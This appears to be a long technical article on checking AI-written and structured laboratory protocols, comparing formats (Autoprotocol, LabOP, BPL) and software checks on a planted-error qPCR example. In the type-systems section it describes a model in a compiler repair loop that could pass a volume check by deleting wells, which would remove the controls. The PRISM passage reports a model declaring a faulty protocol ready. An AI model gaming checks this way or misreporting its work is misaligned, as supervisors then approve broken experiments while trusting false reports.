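BioProBench also tests error detection. A language model changed a reagent, a value or an operation in a correct step, and biologists checked every item in the test set. The tested models had to judge whether a step was valid in its context. 80% of GPT-4 Turbo's warnings were correct, but it caught only 16% of the errors. DeepSeek-R1 caught 66%, but 38% of its warnings were false alarms. When models also had to explain their answers, they often gave a wrong reason for a correct answer.

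These are old models. BioProBench later tested newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and reports that even the most advanced still omit necessary steps. Stronger models have come out since, but for now it seems sensible for a reviewer to look for missing steps as well as wrong ones.

### SciRecipe's paired steps

A more direct compromise is to write every step twice. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-based Reward Mechanism*, did this in SciRecipe, a dataset built from about 12,000 protocols. They used it to train Thoth, a language model that writes protocols. Thoth first produces each step as a structured record with one action, the objects involved and the parameters. It then writes a matching sentence for people. With its unit restored, step 4 of the qPCR protocol might look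 like this:

`{"action": "add", "objects": ["template"], "parameters": ["2 µL", "columns 1 to 7", "fresh tip for each column"]}`

A supervisor can read the sentence "Add 2 µL of template to columns 1 to 7, with a fresh tip for each column" without learning any notation.

During training, software checks that at least 95% of the terms in each structured step also appear in its sentence, so a step with fewer than 20 terms can't lose any. The check doesn't measure additions, although Sun and colleagues tell the model not to add anything to the sentence. If a robot followed the structured steps while a supervisor read the sentences, the supervisor might approve "Add the template and seal the plate" when the structured step included only adding the template.

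The format has other weaknesses for a reviewer. It lists parameters without labels, so a missing volume doesn't leave an empty slot the way it does in AutoDSL. Safety precautions go in a separate section at the end, whereas Giraldo's guideline calls for a warning at the critical step.

Sun and colleagues also score the order of steps more strictly than BioPlanner does. A protocol gets 1 if its actions follow the reference order, even with some missing or added, and 0 otherwise. For the five qPCR functions above, the two methods give these results:

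| Change to the protocol | Effect on the plate | BioPlanner's order score (0 is best) | SciRecipe's order score (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No seal | Wells dry out | 0.2 | 1 |
| Water added before template | None | 0.4 | 0 |

Both methods give a higher score to the protocol that ruins the plate. SciRecipe's full score does penalize a wrong number of steps, but one missing step out of five lowers the score by only 13%. Parameters also count half as much as objects, so a single wrong temperature has little effect. These rules may be reasonable for training a model, where the aim is to reward gradual improvement, but a laboratory shouldn't treat a high score as a sign that a protocol is safe to run.

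Some newer tests no longer depend on matching a reference step by step. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) draws its 149 tasks from changes that scientists made to published protocols during real experiments. According to *K-Bench* (2026), *BenchBench-Protocol* marks free-text answers against weighted criteria, giving up an unambiguous answer key to stay closer to real scientific work. If that approach spreads, pseudocode will lose much of its original purpose, which was to aid scoring, and whether to keep it will depend more on how well it serves reviewers and robots.

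## Autoprotocol and LabOP: formats shared by people and machines

Nobody has to run BioPlanner's pseudocode, so an impossible step can go unnoticed. Autoprotocol and LabOP were designed so that a scientist could review a protocol and a laboratory's software could carry it out from the same source. The reviewer would then be approving the robot's instructions, or at least text generated from the same source.

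### An Autoprotocol file

Autoprotocol comes from Transcriptic, a company that let customers run experiments on its robots over the internet. Campus Technology's *Transcriptic Launches Science-as-a-Service Platform* (2014) reported the service's launch that July. Bryan (2015), in *Protocol specification using Autoprotocol*, repeated the company's description of the language as "understandable by both humans and computers".

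An Autoprotocol file uses JSON, a common text format that puts data into labelled fields inside nested brackets. The "refs" section lists the containers, which are either new or already in the laboratory's inventory. For each container, the author has to choose where to store it afterwards or mark it for disposal. The "instructions" section lists operations such as pipetting, sealing and incubating. Quantities consist of a number, a colon and a unit.

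Step 3 of the qPCR protocol would begin roughly as follows in the short notation of the older Autoprotocol documentation. The example uses one corner of a standard 96-well plate in place of the 24-well plate.

```json
{
  "refs": {
    "master_mix": { "id": "ct1xae8jabbe6", "discard": true },
    "qpcr_plate": { "new": "96-pcr", "discard": true }
  },
  "instructions": [
    { "op": "pipette",
      "groups": [
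        { "transfer": [
          { "from": "master_mix/0", "to": "qpcr_plate/0",  "volume": "18:microliter" },
          { "from": "master_mix/0", "to": "qpcr_plate/12", "volume": "18:microliter" },
          { "from": "master_mix/0", "to": "qpcr_plate/24", "volume": "18:microliter" }
        ] }
      ] }
  ]
}
```

These three transfers fill column 1, and another 21 would follow. Well numbering starts at zero and runs along each row of 12, so A1 is well 0 and B1 is well 12. The no-template controls in column 8 are wells 7, 19 and 31.

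Newer files are longer. According to Autoprotocol's *Changelog*, the developers replaced the short transfer in August 2018 with an instruction called `liquid_handle`, which lists the source and destination separately. It breaks the work at each into smaller movements, with details such as tip height and flow rate. The 18 µL appears as a negative volume at the tube and a positive one at the well. An automation engineer may need these details, but they don't help a supervisor decide whether 18 µL is the right amount.

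Even so, authors can omit some parameters from the file, and the company running the robots then applies its own defaults. According to Autoprotocol (2021), the library's documentation, a laboratory may also run instructions in a different order from the one listed, as long as each comes after the steps it depends on. An author who cares about timing has to add a separate time constraint.

### What the library rejects

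Users write a short Python program with Autoprotocol's library to generate the JSON, since few people would type it all by hand. A companion tool, the harness, passes the program the values for a particular run, such as samples and volumes.

The library rejects a container if its type is unknown, if another container has the same name, or if the author hasn't specified whether to store or discard it. The harness rejects references to wells or containers that don't exist, and quantities that aren't in the required form. These checks would catch some of the five errors on the qPCR plate but not others.

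| Planted error | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "2" with no unit | Rejected | A quantity needs a number, a colon and a unit |
| 432 µL taken from a 360 µL batch | Accepted | The transfer function subtracts volumes but doesn't check the result |
| No seal before heating | Uncertain | The library covers plates automatically before some operations, but the harness adds seals only at the end of a run |
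| Used tip for the no-template control | Accepted | The library has no rule about controls |
| 72 °C instead of 60 °C | Accepted | Any temperature in the right form will pass |

The most surprising omission is a check for the shortage of master mix, because the library already subtracts each transfer from the source's recorded volume (Autoprotocol, 2021). After 24 transfers, the tube's recorded volume would be −72 µL, and the program would continue. The library also has a function that calculates how much liquid in a well is usable, but the transfer function doesn't call it.

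Autoprotocol handles overfilling similarly. Directly setting a well's volume above its maximum raises an error, but adding liquid beyond that maximum doesn't, even though the description of the function for adding volume lists such an error. Acoustic transfer, which moves tiny droplets with sound, is an exception, since the documentation lists an error for too little liquid in the source. Transcriptic's own systems may have applied further checks after a customer submitted a file.

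The tip error would be easy to submit and hard to see. By default the library writes a separate instruction for each transfer. To reproduce the planted error, a programmer would put the positive control and the water in one transfer and set `one_tip=True`. The library then checks only that every movement uses the same type of tip. The finished JSON doesn't include the phrase "one tip", so a reviewer has to infer the reuse from several wells sharing an instruction.

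The Autoprotocol harness can also let missing or invalid values through. If a user leaves out the template volume, it fills in a default or, if there is none, passes on an empty value. It would accept "2:minute" as a volume, because it checks only that the unit is real. The transfer function should reject both the empty value and the time later, because it needs a value that converts to microlitres.

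The harness offers one check that a person can do by eye, a dye test in which the robot runs the protocol with orange dye instead of samples and water instead of reagents. If the master mix tube started with 360 µL of dye, the last four wells should end up almost empty. The test uses a plate and some robot time, and it can't reveal a wrong temperature. The harness blocks the test if any container already has an inventory code, which keeps dye out of real samples.

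Autoprotocol's own documentation suggests that people don't always notice errors in this notation. One example uses the plate type `394-pcr`, which the library would reject and which is almost certainly a typo for 384. In an example of acoustic transfer, the default droplet size of 25 nanolitres becomes 25 microlitres in the JSON. Another example specifies an ideal delay of 30 seconds, but the JSON below it contains 5 minutes. Documentation probably gets less scrutiny than a protocol that someone is about to run. Still, the droplet size is wrong by a factor of a thousand, like the unit error that spoiled a plate at Ginkgo, and it appears in a labelled field with its unit written out.

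### LabOP's diagrams

LabOP, formerly PAML (Protocol Activity Modeling Language), grew out of a US defence research programme. More than 100 researchers at over 20 organisations had to share protocols between laboratories that used different robots. Bartley and colleagues concluded that a common format had to produce readable text, work on different machines and represent any sequence of steps, including loops and branches.

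They argue that no earlier format did all of this. Their objection that software can't validate prose also applies to electronic notebooks and reporting standards. General workflow languages can represent almost any process, but they are so abstract that a biologist may not see how to apply them to a protocol. Autoprotocol is definite enough for a machine, but it has no branches or loops and describes some actions in too much detail, such as by breaking mixing with a pipette into separate liquid movements. Two LabOP authors worked at Strateos, the company that Transcriptic had become, so these criticisms came partly from insiders.

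The argument against prose protocols is weaker than it was in 2023, because language models can now read them and look for mistakes. The models did this poorly in BioProBench's original tests. Newer ones may do better, but they still have to interpret each sentence before they can check it. When a structured protocol gives a definite source, volume and destination for every transfer, ordinary software can add up the volumes and get the same answer every time.

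LabOP represents a protocol as an activity diagram in UML (Unified Modeling Language), a standard notation from software engineering. Each box is an activity. Control-flow arrows set the order of the activities, and data-flow arrows show what passes between them, such as a plate or a measurement. Software follows the diagram by moving tokens along the arrows. An activity can start once every incoming arrow holds a token. It uses up those tokens and places new ones on its outgoing arrows.

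In a diagram of the qPCR plate protocol, the step for adding template would start only after receiving a token from the step for dispensing master mix. If the author forgot the step for sealing the plate, an arrow would run straight from adding water to heating. The diagram would still be valid, but a reader who knows the technique might spot the gap more easily than in a page of JSON.

The boxes come from libraries of basic operations, called primitives. Bartley and colleagues adapted the first four libraries from Autoprotocol and grouped them by the equipment each operation needs. Anyone can add more. An operation can act on a whole group of wells, so the master mix step needs one dispensing box rather than 24 transfers.

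The file behind the diagram is in RDF, a format that breaks information into statements, each made up of a thing, a property and a value. Each thing has a unique identifier in the style of a web address, so a reagent can link to its entry in PubChem, a public database of chemicals. The link identifies the reagent more precisely than a word such as "buffer".

Users can build a LabOP protocol in Python, though Bartley and colleagues accept that this isn't feasible for many experimentalists. The Bioprotocols Community's *The Laboratory Open Protocol Language (LabOP)* describes a web-based editor that lets users assemble protocols visually instead, with little code.

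### What the LabOP demonstrations showed

Bartley and colleagues demonstrated LabOP with a short procedure for calibrating a plate reader, an instrument that measures how much light a sample absorbs. The user puts water in four wells and a suspension of silica in another four, then measures all eight. Hundreds of laboratories had already used the procedure. In LabOP, its three steps become 11 activities because choosing the plate, selecting the wells and handling the inputs and outputs each appear separately in the diagram.

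The software simulates the protocol and translates each activity as it goes. It produced a readable "paper protocol" and an Autoprotocol file from the calibration source. It can also target Opentrons pipetting robots, which are widely used. Each material in the paper version links to its PubChem entry, where the reader can find suppliers.

Translating a protocol for a robot can involve choices that don't appear in the paper version. The calibration calls for a 96-well plate, and a technician would pick a suitable one. An Opentrons robot needs the exact brand because dimensions differ between brands. The prototype arbitrarily picks a plate that fits the description from the laboratory's inventory. This is usually harmless, but the supervisor may have approved only a "96-well plate" and not the specific one the robot will use.

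Converting a LabOP protocol to Autoprotocol also loses some structure. The software has to write out every repetition of a loop in full. Where a protocol branches, for example to repeat a measurement that falls outside the expected range, the software may have to produce several files and let a person choose the next one. Converting the result back into LabOP isn't generally possible.

LabOP's validator checks whether a protocol is complete and consistent as a data structure. In the demonstration, it rejected a diagram whose start, end and parameters weren't connected. Bartley and colleagues say the simulation could also help detect an overfilled container, but they list reasoning about sample contents as future work. The 2023 prototype would therefore probably not have detected the 72 µL shortage on the qPCR plate.

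These demonstrations show that one source can produce both instructions for a person and code for a robot, but they are weak evidence that the formats help people review protocols. A three-step calibration is an easy case, and the execution record in the paper comes from a simulated run with some placeholder values. The researchers didn't test whether scientists could find mistakes in the diagram or the paper version.

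### Correcting translations in XDL

Chemistry has a comparable language called XDL (Chemical Description Language), which Lee Cronin's group at the University of Glasgow introduced in 2020. An XDL file lists the apparatus and reagents, followed by steps such as adding, heating and filtering, with named fields for the quantities. Software drafts the file from the prose of a published synthesis. A chemist checks the draft and can correct it in ordinary language before other software turns it into commands for a particular robot. The group used this process to make 12 compounds from the literature, including the local anaesthetic lidocaine. The process suits review because the chemist can compare the draft with the original text, and any corrections change what the robot will do. With LabOP's paper version, someone still has to transfer handwritten corrections to the source. The 12 syntheses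 show that corrected translations can work, but not how many translation errors a chemist would miss.

### The formats as reading matter

Autoprotocol and LabOP present a reviewer with quite different texts.

| Feature | Autoprotocol JSON | LabOP diagram and RDF file | LabOP paper version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Usually one transfer per well, with robot details in newer files | One box can cover many wells, but three simple steps took 11 activities | Short written steps |
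| Names | Well numbers and inventory codes | Readable labels in the diagram, long identifiers in the file | Ordinary names with links |
| Cautions | Time limits, but no comments | Time limits and decision points | Only what the export software puts into words |
| Comparing versions | Line by line, though one change may affect many lines | Line by line only after sorting the file | Ordinary text comparison |

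Nesting makes the JSON slow to read even when every entry is simple. In the short example above, the 18 µL volume is inside a transfer, which is inside a group, inside an instruction. A programmer can label well 7 "no-template control", but the label goes into a separate part of the file called "outs", which can be far from the steps it explains. To notice the reused tip, a reviewer would have to connect that label with `qpcr_plate/7` and then see which other wells share its instruction.

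Intent is harder to preserve. JSON doesn't allow comments, so an explanation in the Python program never reaches the generated file. Autoprotocol does handle some warnings well. A technician might overlook "Use within ten minutes" in a written protocol, but Autoprotocol can express it as a time constraint that the laboratory's scheduling software has to meet. The constraint doesn't include the reason, though, and it identifies steps by their position in the list, so the reader has to count from zero to find them.

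Comparing versions matters when an AI system revises a protocol that a supervisor has already approved. If the system changes the annealing temperature, an ordinary diff of the two JSON files will highlight a single line. Changing the master mix volume from 18 to 15 µL alters one value in the Python program, but 24 in the short JSON and at least 48 in the newer notation, which records both ends of each transfer. A reviewer could easily skim the repeated changes and miss one well with a different volume.

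Some ways of saving RDF don't fix the order of the statements, so an unchanged protocol can look heavily edited. Bartley and colleagues avoid this by saving one statement per line and sorting the lines. This makes the comparison exact, but each line is a fragment full of identifiers. They also compare two paper versions of the protocol, which is much easier to read, and print a version tag on each so that people at the bench can check which copy they have. That comparison would not show a change that the export software doesn't put into words.

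A supervisor would probably do best with LabOP's paper version or the short Python program behind an Autoprotocol file. The JSON is more useful to an automation engineer who needs to know exactly what the robot will receive. Neither project measured how quickly or accurately people read its format, so this judgement is based on how the texts look.

### Maintenance and use in 2026

Transcriptic merged with another automation company, 3Scan, to form Strateos, which kept the remote laboratory running for several years. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Strateos shifts strategy to on-site cloud labs* (2023) describes sites in Menlo Park and San Diego with more than 200 instruments, which researchers could use through a web browser. In April 2023 Strateos announced that it would concentrate on building private laboratories at its customers' sites.

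Public work on Autoprotocol seems to have stopped at about the same time. DepScope's *autoprotocol*, a 2026 page that tracks software packages, lists version 10.3.0, from 26 April 2023, as the newest release. Ecosyste.ms' *autoprotocol-python*, a mid-2025 record of the code repository, shows that the code had not changed for almost two years. The project had been a substantial effort, with 74 contributors.

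Some use of Autoprotocol continues. DepScope counts 724 downloads a week, although automated systems can account for many such downloads. Strateos or its customers may also still use it in private laboratories, where outsiders wouldn't see it.

LabOP's current status is less clear. The web page of the Bioprotocols Community, which develops LabOP, advertises weekly online meetings, but the latest major workshops listed there were in October 2022. The 2023 paper described plans to use LabOP in collaborations between laboratories and to add exports for protocols.io and for Emerald Cloud Lab, another remote laboratory. Without evidence of regular use in laboratories, it is safest to treat LabOP as a working prototype rather than an established standard.

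Developers of newer systems, including Culsma and LabCompiler, have often designed their own formats instead of using Autoprotocol or LabOP. A laboratory that adopted either one in 2026 would probably have to maintain much of the software itself, including the part that converts the source into a form a supervisor can read.

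## The case for letting software check consistency before a person reads

Autoprotocol's library subtracts each transfer from the tube's recorded volume, but continues even when the total drops below zero. People who value structured protocols mainly because software can check them see this as a wasted opportunity. They argue that software can catch most errors in volumes, units and the order of steps before a supervisor reads the protocol, and that it matters little whether the supervisor finds the structured version easier to read than prose.

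The case for checking with software first is strongest for long protocols. The prompts in *Supplementary Information for PRISM* (2026), written for a system that plans and tests robot protocols, require a separate line for every transfer and forbid shorthand such as "repeat for wells". In that system's qPCR protocol, a well with template needs five transfers and a control needs four, so two of each take 18 lines. Written the same way, the 24-well plate would take 117. Few people would read the 90th line as carefully as the first, and a wrong volume there looks much like the right ones around it.

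Software adds up 117 volumes as reliably as 18. It can also repeat the whole check whenever an AI system revises the protocol, while a person who approved the previous version will probably look only at the changes. The reviewer can then concentrate on questions that need scientific judgement, such as whether the primers suit the target.

How much this helps depends on which errors software really catches. The main methods are schema checks, state tracking, type systems and assay rules.

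### Schema checks

A schema check tests whether every required field is present and has the right form and unit. For step 4 of the qPCR protocol, the schema might require a source, a destination and a volume, and define a volume as a positive number followed by nL, µL or mL. The entry "2" fails because it has no unit. The other four errors pass because 360 µL and 18 µL are both valid volumes, 72 °C is a valid temperature, the reused tip is a valid tip, and the missing seal has no entry to test.

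A stricter schema could expose the missing seal by requiring the heating step to include a field for how the plate is covered, which would be left blank here. But whoever wrote the schema would have to think of evaporation first to know the field was needed.

Smith and colleagues ran this kind of check on GPT-5's experiments at Ginkgo. They built the schema with Pydantic, a Python library for validating data, and used it to verify that each design was scientifically valid and that the robots could carry it out. The first aim is ambitious for a schema, because a volume a thousand times too small can still be correctly formatted. That may be how the plate with the nanolitre bug got through.

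### State tracking

In state tracking, software records what each container holds after every step and reports impossible operations. Volumes are simple to track. When a step moves a volume *v* from container A to container B, the software allows it only if A holds at least *v* and B has room for *v* more. It then subtracts *v* from A's total and adds it to B's.

On the qPCR plate, the tube of master mix starts with 360 µL and loses 18 µL per well. The robot fills the plate column by column, so the running total looks like this:

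| Transfer | Well | In the tube before | In the tube after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 | 360 µL | 342 µL |
| 2 | B1 | 342 µL | 324 µL |
| … | … | … | … |
| 19 | A7 | 36 µL | 18 µL |
| 20 | B7 | 18 µL | 0 µL |
| 21 | C7 | 0 µL | Impossible |

The software stops at C7 and can report that the tube is empty with four wells still to fill. The reviewer learns where the error is and how large it is without doing any multiplication.

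Correcting the batch to exactly 432 µL would pass this tracker's check but might not fill the plate, because some liquid stays in the tube and the tips. PRISM's prompts specify at least 10% extra of every reagent, which brings this batch to 475.2 µL, or 27 reactions' worth after rounding up. A tracker can enforce this margin only if someone has set it.

Tracking also catches some unit errors indirectly. PRISM's prompts give each well of a PCR plate a working volume of 100 µL, so a template volume of 2 mL would overflow the well and fail the check. A volume of 2 nL would fit and pass, although the well would contain almost no template.

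The same bookkeeping works for things other than liquid. If the software records whether a plate has a seal, and the heating operation requires one, it will catch a missing sealing step before the plate goes into the instrument. It can also record that the tip from column 7 has touched the positive control, but that alone doesn't make the next transfer with that tip an error, since reusing a tip is often harmless.

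In 2010, BioCoder's developers built an early volume tracker, an overflow detector that simulates a protocol and reports any attempt to overfill a container or remove more than it holds. When a step leaves an uncertain amount behind, such as removing liquid after a spin, the detector tracks both the smallest and largest possible volumes and reports a problem if either could cause one.

The developers ran the detector on all 66 of their encoded protocols and on the programs written by the two students in their user study. It found the empty-tube fault that the students' programs shared with the developers' reference code. An optional step moved the liquid to a new tube, but the later instructions still referred to the old one. The developers and both students had missed an error that simple arithmetic could detect, although the students had learned from the developers' examples, so the oversights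 weren't fully independent. The detector also revealed that BioCoder let writers declare a container of liquid without giving its volume, and the developers then made the volume compulsory.

Both faults came from the code, though, rather than the laboratory methods. Someone following the original prose would have picked up the tube with the liquid in it. This is good evidence that anyone who formalises a protocol should also run a tracker on it, but weaker evidence that trackers find many errors in protocols already in use. The developers don't describe the detector finding any volume errors in the original texts.

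### Simulating the robots

A protocol for several robots can also fail because a plate is in the wrong place or a door is shut. *PRISM* (Hsu, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Argonne National Laboratory that simulates the robots' movements before a run. A language model writes the protocol as a list of robot actions. The laboratory's control software first applies a schema check, which confirms that the required fields are present, the laboratory has the named robots, and each robot can perform the requested action.

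The same commands then go to a digital twin, a three-dimensional virtual copy of the laboratory. The simulation stops if two objects collide unexpectedly, an arm reaches for a plate that isn't there, or a movement is out of range. It then describes the problem in plain English, and the language model revises the protocol and tries again.

Hsu and colleagues tested six models on a qPCR protocol. Five left out the steps to open the thermocycler (which heats and cools the plate) and the plate reader before inserting a plate. Each action was valid by itself, so a schema check could not detect the problem. GPT-5 made no such mistake, and the others corrected theirs after two or three simulations in all. Two corrected only the instance that the simulation had reported and left the same mistake elsewhere, which is a good reason to repeat the whole check after every repair.

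The researchers also switched the simulation off to test whether a model could find its own errors. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a plan that would put two plates in the plate reader at once. When asked to review its work, the model found the clash and moved the first plate, but the new position blocked the second plate's route. Another review fixed that. After a final review, the model judged the protocol ready, although the protocol would still have pushed plates into closed machines and turned some plates the wrong way. This was one trial with a 2025 model, and newer models would probably do better. Still, it supports the idea that a definite error message from a simulation is more useful than asking a model to look again.

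Passing the simulation is little evidence that the chemistry will work. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite eventually produced a protocol with no collisions, but that protocol didn't remove the seal from the plate before the plate reader took its measurement. A researcher had to point this out. The missing seal on the qPCR plate would also pass, because an unsealed plate doesn't collide with anything. So would the shortage of master mix, because the simulation contains no liquids.

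In PRISM, language models calculate the volumes and check the plan before the simulation starts. Given only a general goal, GPT-5 made some volume errors before reaching a correct plan, and none of the four other models in that test produced a fully correct one within three rounds of revision. Ordinary software for tracking volumes would be easy to add. Hsu and colleagues also have a researcher review the final protocol, partly in case the model has damaged the experiment while fixing the robots' movements.

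### Type systems

In programming, a type labels what kind of thing a value is, such as a volume or a time. A type system is a set of rules about which operations accept which types. The compiler, a program that translates the source into instructions for a machine, checks the whole protocol against these rules before anything runs. If a step needs a volume, the compiler will reject both 2 minutes and a 2 with no unit.

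Types can also describe chemicals. *BioScript* (Ott, Loveless and colleagues, 2021) presents a language for small chips that move droplets with electric fields. Its types come from two US government agencies, which sorted 9,800 chemicals into 68 groups by how they react. The compiler looks up each mixture in a table of these groups and rejects it if any combination is hazardous. A chemical can belong to several groups, and the product of a mixture keeps its ingredients' groups because traces of the ingredients remain.

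BioScript also prevents a program from using the same fluid twice. Once a step has mixed two fluids, their old names no longer refer to anything, and a later instruction that uses one of those names won't compile. This rule would probably have caught the empty tube in BioCoder.

Ott and colleagues encoded five real accidents, including one in which someone mixed two swimming pool cleaners and produced a toxic gas. The compiler rejected all five. It accepted every safe procedure they tried, 14 by their count, although their results list only 12. They also proved that a program that passes can't reach a forbidden mixture or a used-up fluid. This proof is a much stronger guarantee than a test on examples, but it covers only the hazards in the table. BioScript doesn't check temperature, volume or concentration, so it would not flag 72 °C or the master mix. Users can also override it, since chemists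 sometimes need a hazardous reaction.

The Biology Protocol Language (BPL) applies the idea to ordinary laboratory work. According to *Towards autonomous biology*, the 2026 preprint that introduced it, every quantity has a unit, every reagent has a declared physical form, and the compiler tracks the state of every container. BPL would reject the "2" on the qPCR plate. It could also reject a step that heats an unsealed plate, if the state it tracks includes whether the plate is sealed.

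A second program, BPL-COGEN, translates written procedures into BPL. A language model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) drafts the code, the compiler lists the errors, and the model revises the draft until it compiles. On 300 papers from the journal *Nature Protocols*, the system scored 95.1 for fidelity, a measure of how completely the translation preserved the source. The researchers also built a library of fluorescent protein variants and adapted a method for separating chemicals. They report that one BPL source gave reproducible results both by hand and with a pipetting robot.

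Bota Biosciences (2026), the company behind BPL, describes the same figure in a press release as 95.1% "first-pass consistency" and says it rose to 98.6% after two rounds of feedback. The preprint's abstract gives 95.1 as the score of the whole pipeline, so it is unclear whether that figure comes before or after the repairs. Bota has a commercial interest in the result. In March 2026 it was promoting the language as a proprietary part of its laboratory platform, though it released the source code under an open licence in June.

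Either way, fidelity doesn't measure how many errors the compiler catches. A perfect translation of the qPCR protocol would still contain 72 °C.

In the repair loop, the model can clear an error by damaging the experiment. Suppose the compiler rejects the qPCR plate because the master mix runs out at C7. The model could prepare a larger batch, or it could delete the last four wells, which would also satisfy a volume check but would remove all three no-template controls. Li and colleagues try to prevent such changes in LabCompiler by comparing every repair with the original protocol. A reviewer who receives only the final version can't tell which repair the model made, so the list of compiler errors and changes should come with it.

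### Assay rules

An assay rule is an explicit requirement of one kind of experiment. For qPCR, one rule might require a fresh tip before a no-template control, and another might require a seal before heating. Neither rule follows from arithmetic or from what the robot can do, so someone who knows the technique has to write it down.

With all four methods in place, the planted errors come out as follows:

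| Planted error | Schema check | State tracking | Type system | Assay rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "2" with no unit | Caught | Can't add it up | Caught | Missed |
| 432 µL from a 360 µL batch | Missed | Caught at C7 | Missed, unless it also tracks volumes | Missed |
| No seal before heating | Caught if a field asks for it | Caught if it tracks seals | Caught if heating accepts only sealed plates | Caught if a rule requires a seal |
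| Used tip for the no-template control | Missed | Recorded, but not as an error | Missed | Caught |
| 72 °C instead of 60 °C | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught only if a rule limits the temperature |

The unit and the shortage are easy to find because general-purpose software can detect them in any protocol. Any of the four methods could catch the missing seal, but only if somebody had anticipated that a seal might be missing.

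The best test of assay rules so far comes from Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*. They wrote 22 rules for common laboratory procedures and stored them in a structured file. Each rule has a plain-English statement, a severity level and the kind of experiment it applies to. One requires a fresh tip between any PCR template and the no-template control, a rule that step 5 of the qPCR protocol breaks. Others cover the order of dilutions, missing steps, and reagents in the wrong wells.

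The researchers collected 24 Python scripts for the Opentrons OT-2, a low-cost pipetting robot. They took 11 from Opentrons' official tutorials and protocol library as correct examples, and planted one error in each of the other 13. They then gave a language model the rules, notes on how the robot's commands work, and one script at a time. The model had to go through the rules, name any wells that broke them, and pass or fail the script.

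Two of the tutorials turned out to contain real errors. Both were scripts for serial dilution, in which each well holds a weaker solution than the one before, and they reused a tip when a fresh one was needed. This is probably the most persuasive result in the study, because nobody had planted these errors and the scripts came from the robot's manufacturer. Setty and colleagues reclassified the two scripts as faulty, which left 15 faulty and nine correct.

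They report the results as F1 scores, which combine the share of warnings that are right with the share of errors found. With *TP* for errors found, *FP* for false alarms and *FN* for errors missed, the formula is:

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

The best combinations of rules and a model found all 15 faulty scripts and raised one false alarm, for an F1 score of 30/31, or 0.968. Under the original labels, the two tutorial bugs would have counted as false alarms, and the score would have been 26/29, or 0.897.

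| Method | Faulty scripts found (of 15) | False alarms (of 9 correct scripts) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules with o4-mini, Claude Opus 4 or Nemotron-3 Ultra | 15 | 1 | 0.968 |
| Rules with GPT-4o | 15 | 2 | 0.938 |
| Rules with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15 | 3 | 0.909 |
| Claude Opus 4 alone | 15 | 3 | 0.909 |
| o4-mini alone | 14 | 6 | 0.800 |
| GPT-4o, Nemotron-3 Ultra or Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 15 | 8 | 0.789 |
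| Rules alone | 10 | 2 | 0.741 |

Two entries are derived from the published scores, not reported directly: the two false alarms for rules alone and the script that o4-mini missed. Setty and colleagues report that every model found all 13 planted errors, so o4-mini presumably missed one of the tutorial bugs.

The rules mainly kept the models from flagging correct scripts as faulty. Without the rules, GPT-4o flagged eight of the nine correct scripts, which made its warnings nearly useless. With the rules, the choice of model mattered much less. Nemotron-3 Ultra, which anyone can download, matched the best commercial models, though it took about 57 seconds per script, compared with six for GPT-4o. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4 with the rules found all eight errors in three scripts that each contained two or three errors.

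The rules-only version, which scored low, searched the text of each script for suspicious patterns and missed errors that depended on how the program would run. For example, whether a command inside a loop takes a fresh tip can depend on a default setting that doesn't appear in that line. Software that simulated the script and recorded what each tip had touched would probably catch most such errors without a language model. This would be easier still with a structured protocol that names the tip for every transfer. The study therefore shows that a language model is useful for checking free-form Python, but it doesn't show that one is needed for a stricter format.

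None of these checks covers mistakes at the robot. *A Passive AI System for Verifying Physical State on Automated Liquid Handlers* (2026) describes mistakes people can make when loading the deck, such as putting a plate in the wrong slot, using the wrong tip rack or leaving out a reservoir. After such a mistake, a tracker that starts from the planned layout will record the wrong well contents even if it follows every volume correctly.

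AEGIS has a camera to watch the pipette during a run, but it is much less reliable than the script check. With a large pipette it caught 23 of 36 planted failures and wrongly flagged six of ten normal wells. With a 20 µL pipette, the size that suits the qPCR plate, it caught only about 31%. In live runs with water, its default mode missed all five incomplete dispenses, because clear liquid in a clear tip is hard to see.

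### What false alarms cost

Setty and colleagues call the remaining errors of their script checker "harmless" because it sometimes flags good code but never misses a real bug. That is reasonable for a single script, since a false alarm takes a few minutes to dismiss, while a missed bug that contaminates a control can ruin the whole plate.

The case for software checks is weaker in a laboratory that checks scripts every day. Almost two-thirds of the scripts in the test were faulty, and the share should be far lower in routine use. Suppose a laboratory checks 100 scripts, five of them faulty, and the error rates from the test hold. The best combination would catch all five but wrongly flag about 11 of the other 95, so roughly two in three warnings would be false. GPT-4o without rules would wrongly flag about 84, and only one warning in 18 would be real. If each false alarm took ten minutes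 to check, the best combination would waste just under two hours and GPT-4o without rules 14 hours. The test included only nine correct scripts, too few to establish either rate, but the problem doesn't depend on the exact numbers. A reviewer who finds that most warnings are wrong will start to skim them, and may then dismiss a real one.

Rules that suit one laboratory can also produce too many warnings in another. PRISM's prompts treat any transfer below 5 µL as inaccurate. On the qPCR plate, that rule would flag all 21 additions of template and all three of water. Those warnings might be justified for PRISM's robot, but all 24 would be false for a technician with a good small pipette, and a reviewer could easily overlook the warning about the master mix among them. Software could group the 24 into a single warning. AEGIS names the rule and the wells in each warning, so the reviewer can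 go straight to the relevant lines.

A short list of rules keeps false alarms down, but it also limits what the checker can find. Every planted error in the AEGIS test broke a rule already on the list, and Setty and colleagues describe the test as a measure of rule coverage, not of the ability to find unfamiliar errors. Each script had one error, so the 13 planted errors tested at most 13 of the 22 rules. The models found nearly all the same errors without the list, so they may well find errors that no rule covers, but most of the models also rejected the majority of the good scripts.

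The wrong temperature on the qPCR plate shows how hard it is to get the list of rules right. The kinds of rule that Setty and colleagues describe cover contamination, order, missing steps and misplaced reagents, so they would miss the 72 °C error. A laboratory could add a rule that a combined annealing and copying step must run at 60 to 65 °C. That would catch this error, but it would also flag a correct protocol whose primers were designed for 68 °C. It would also accept 65 °C for the primers on this plate, which need 60 °C.

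## The case that a valid protocol can still be the wrong experiment

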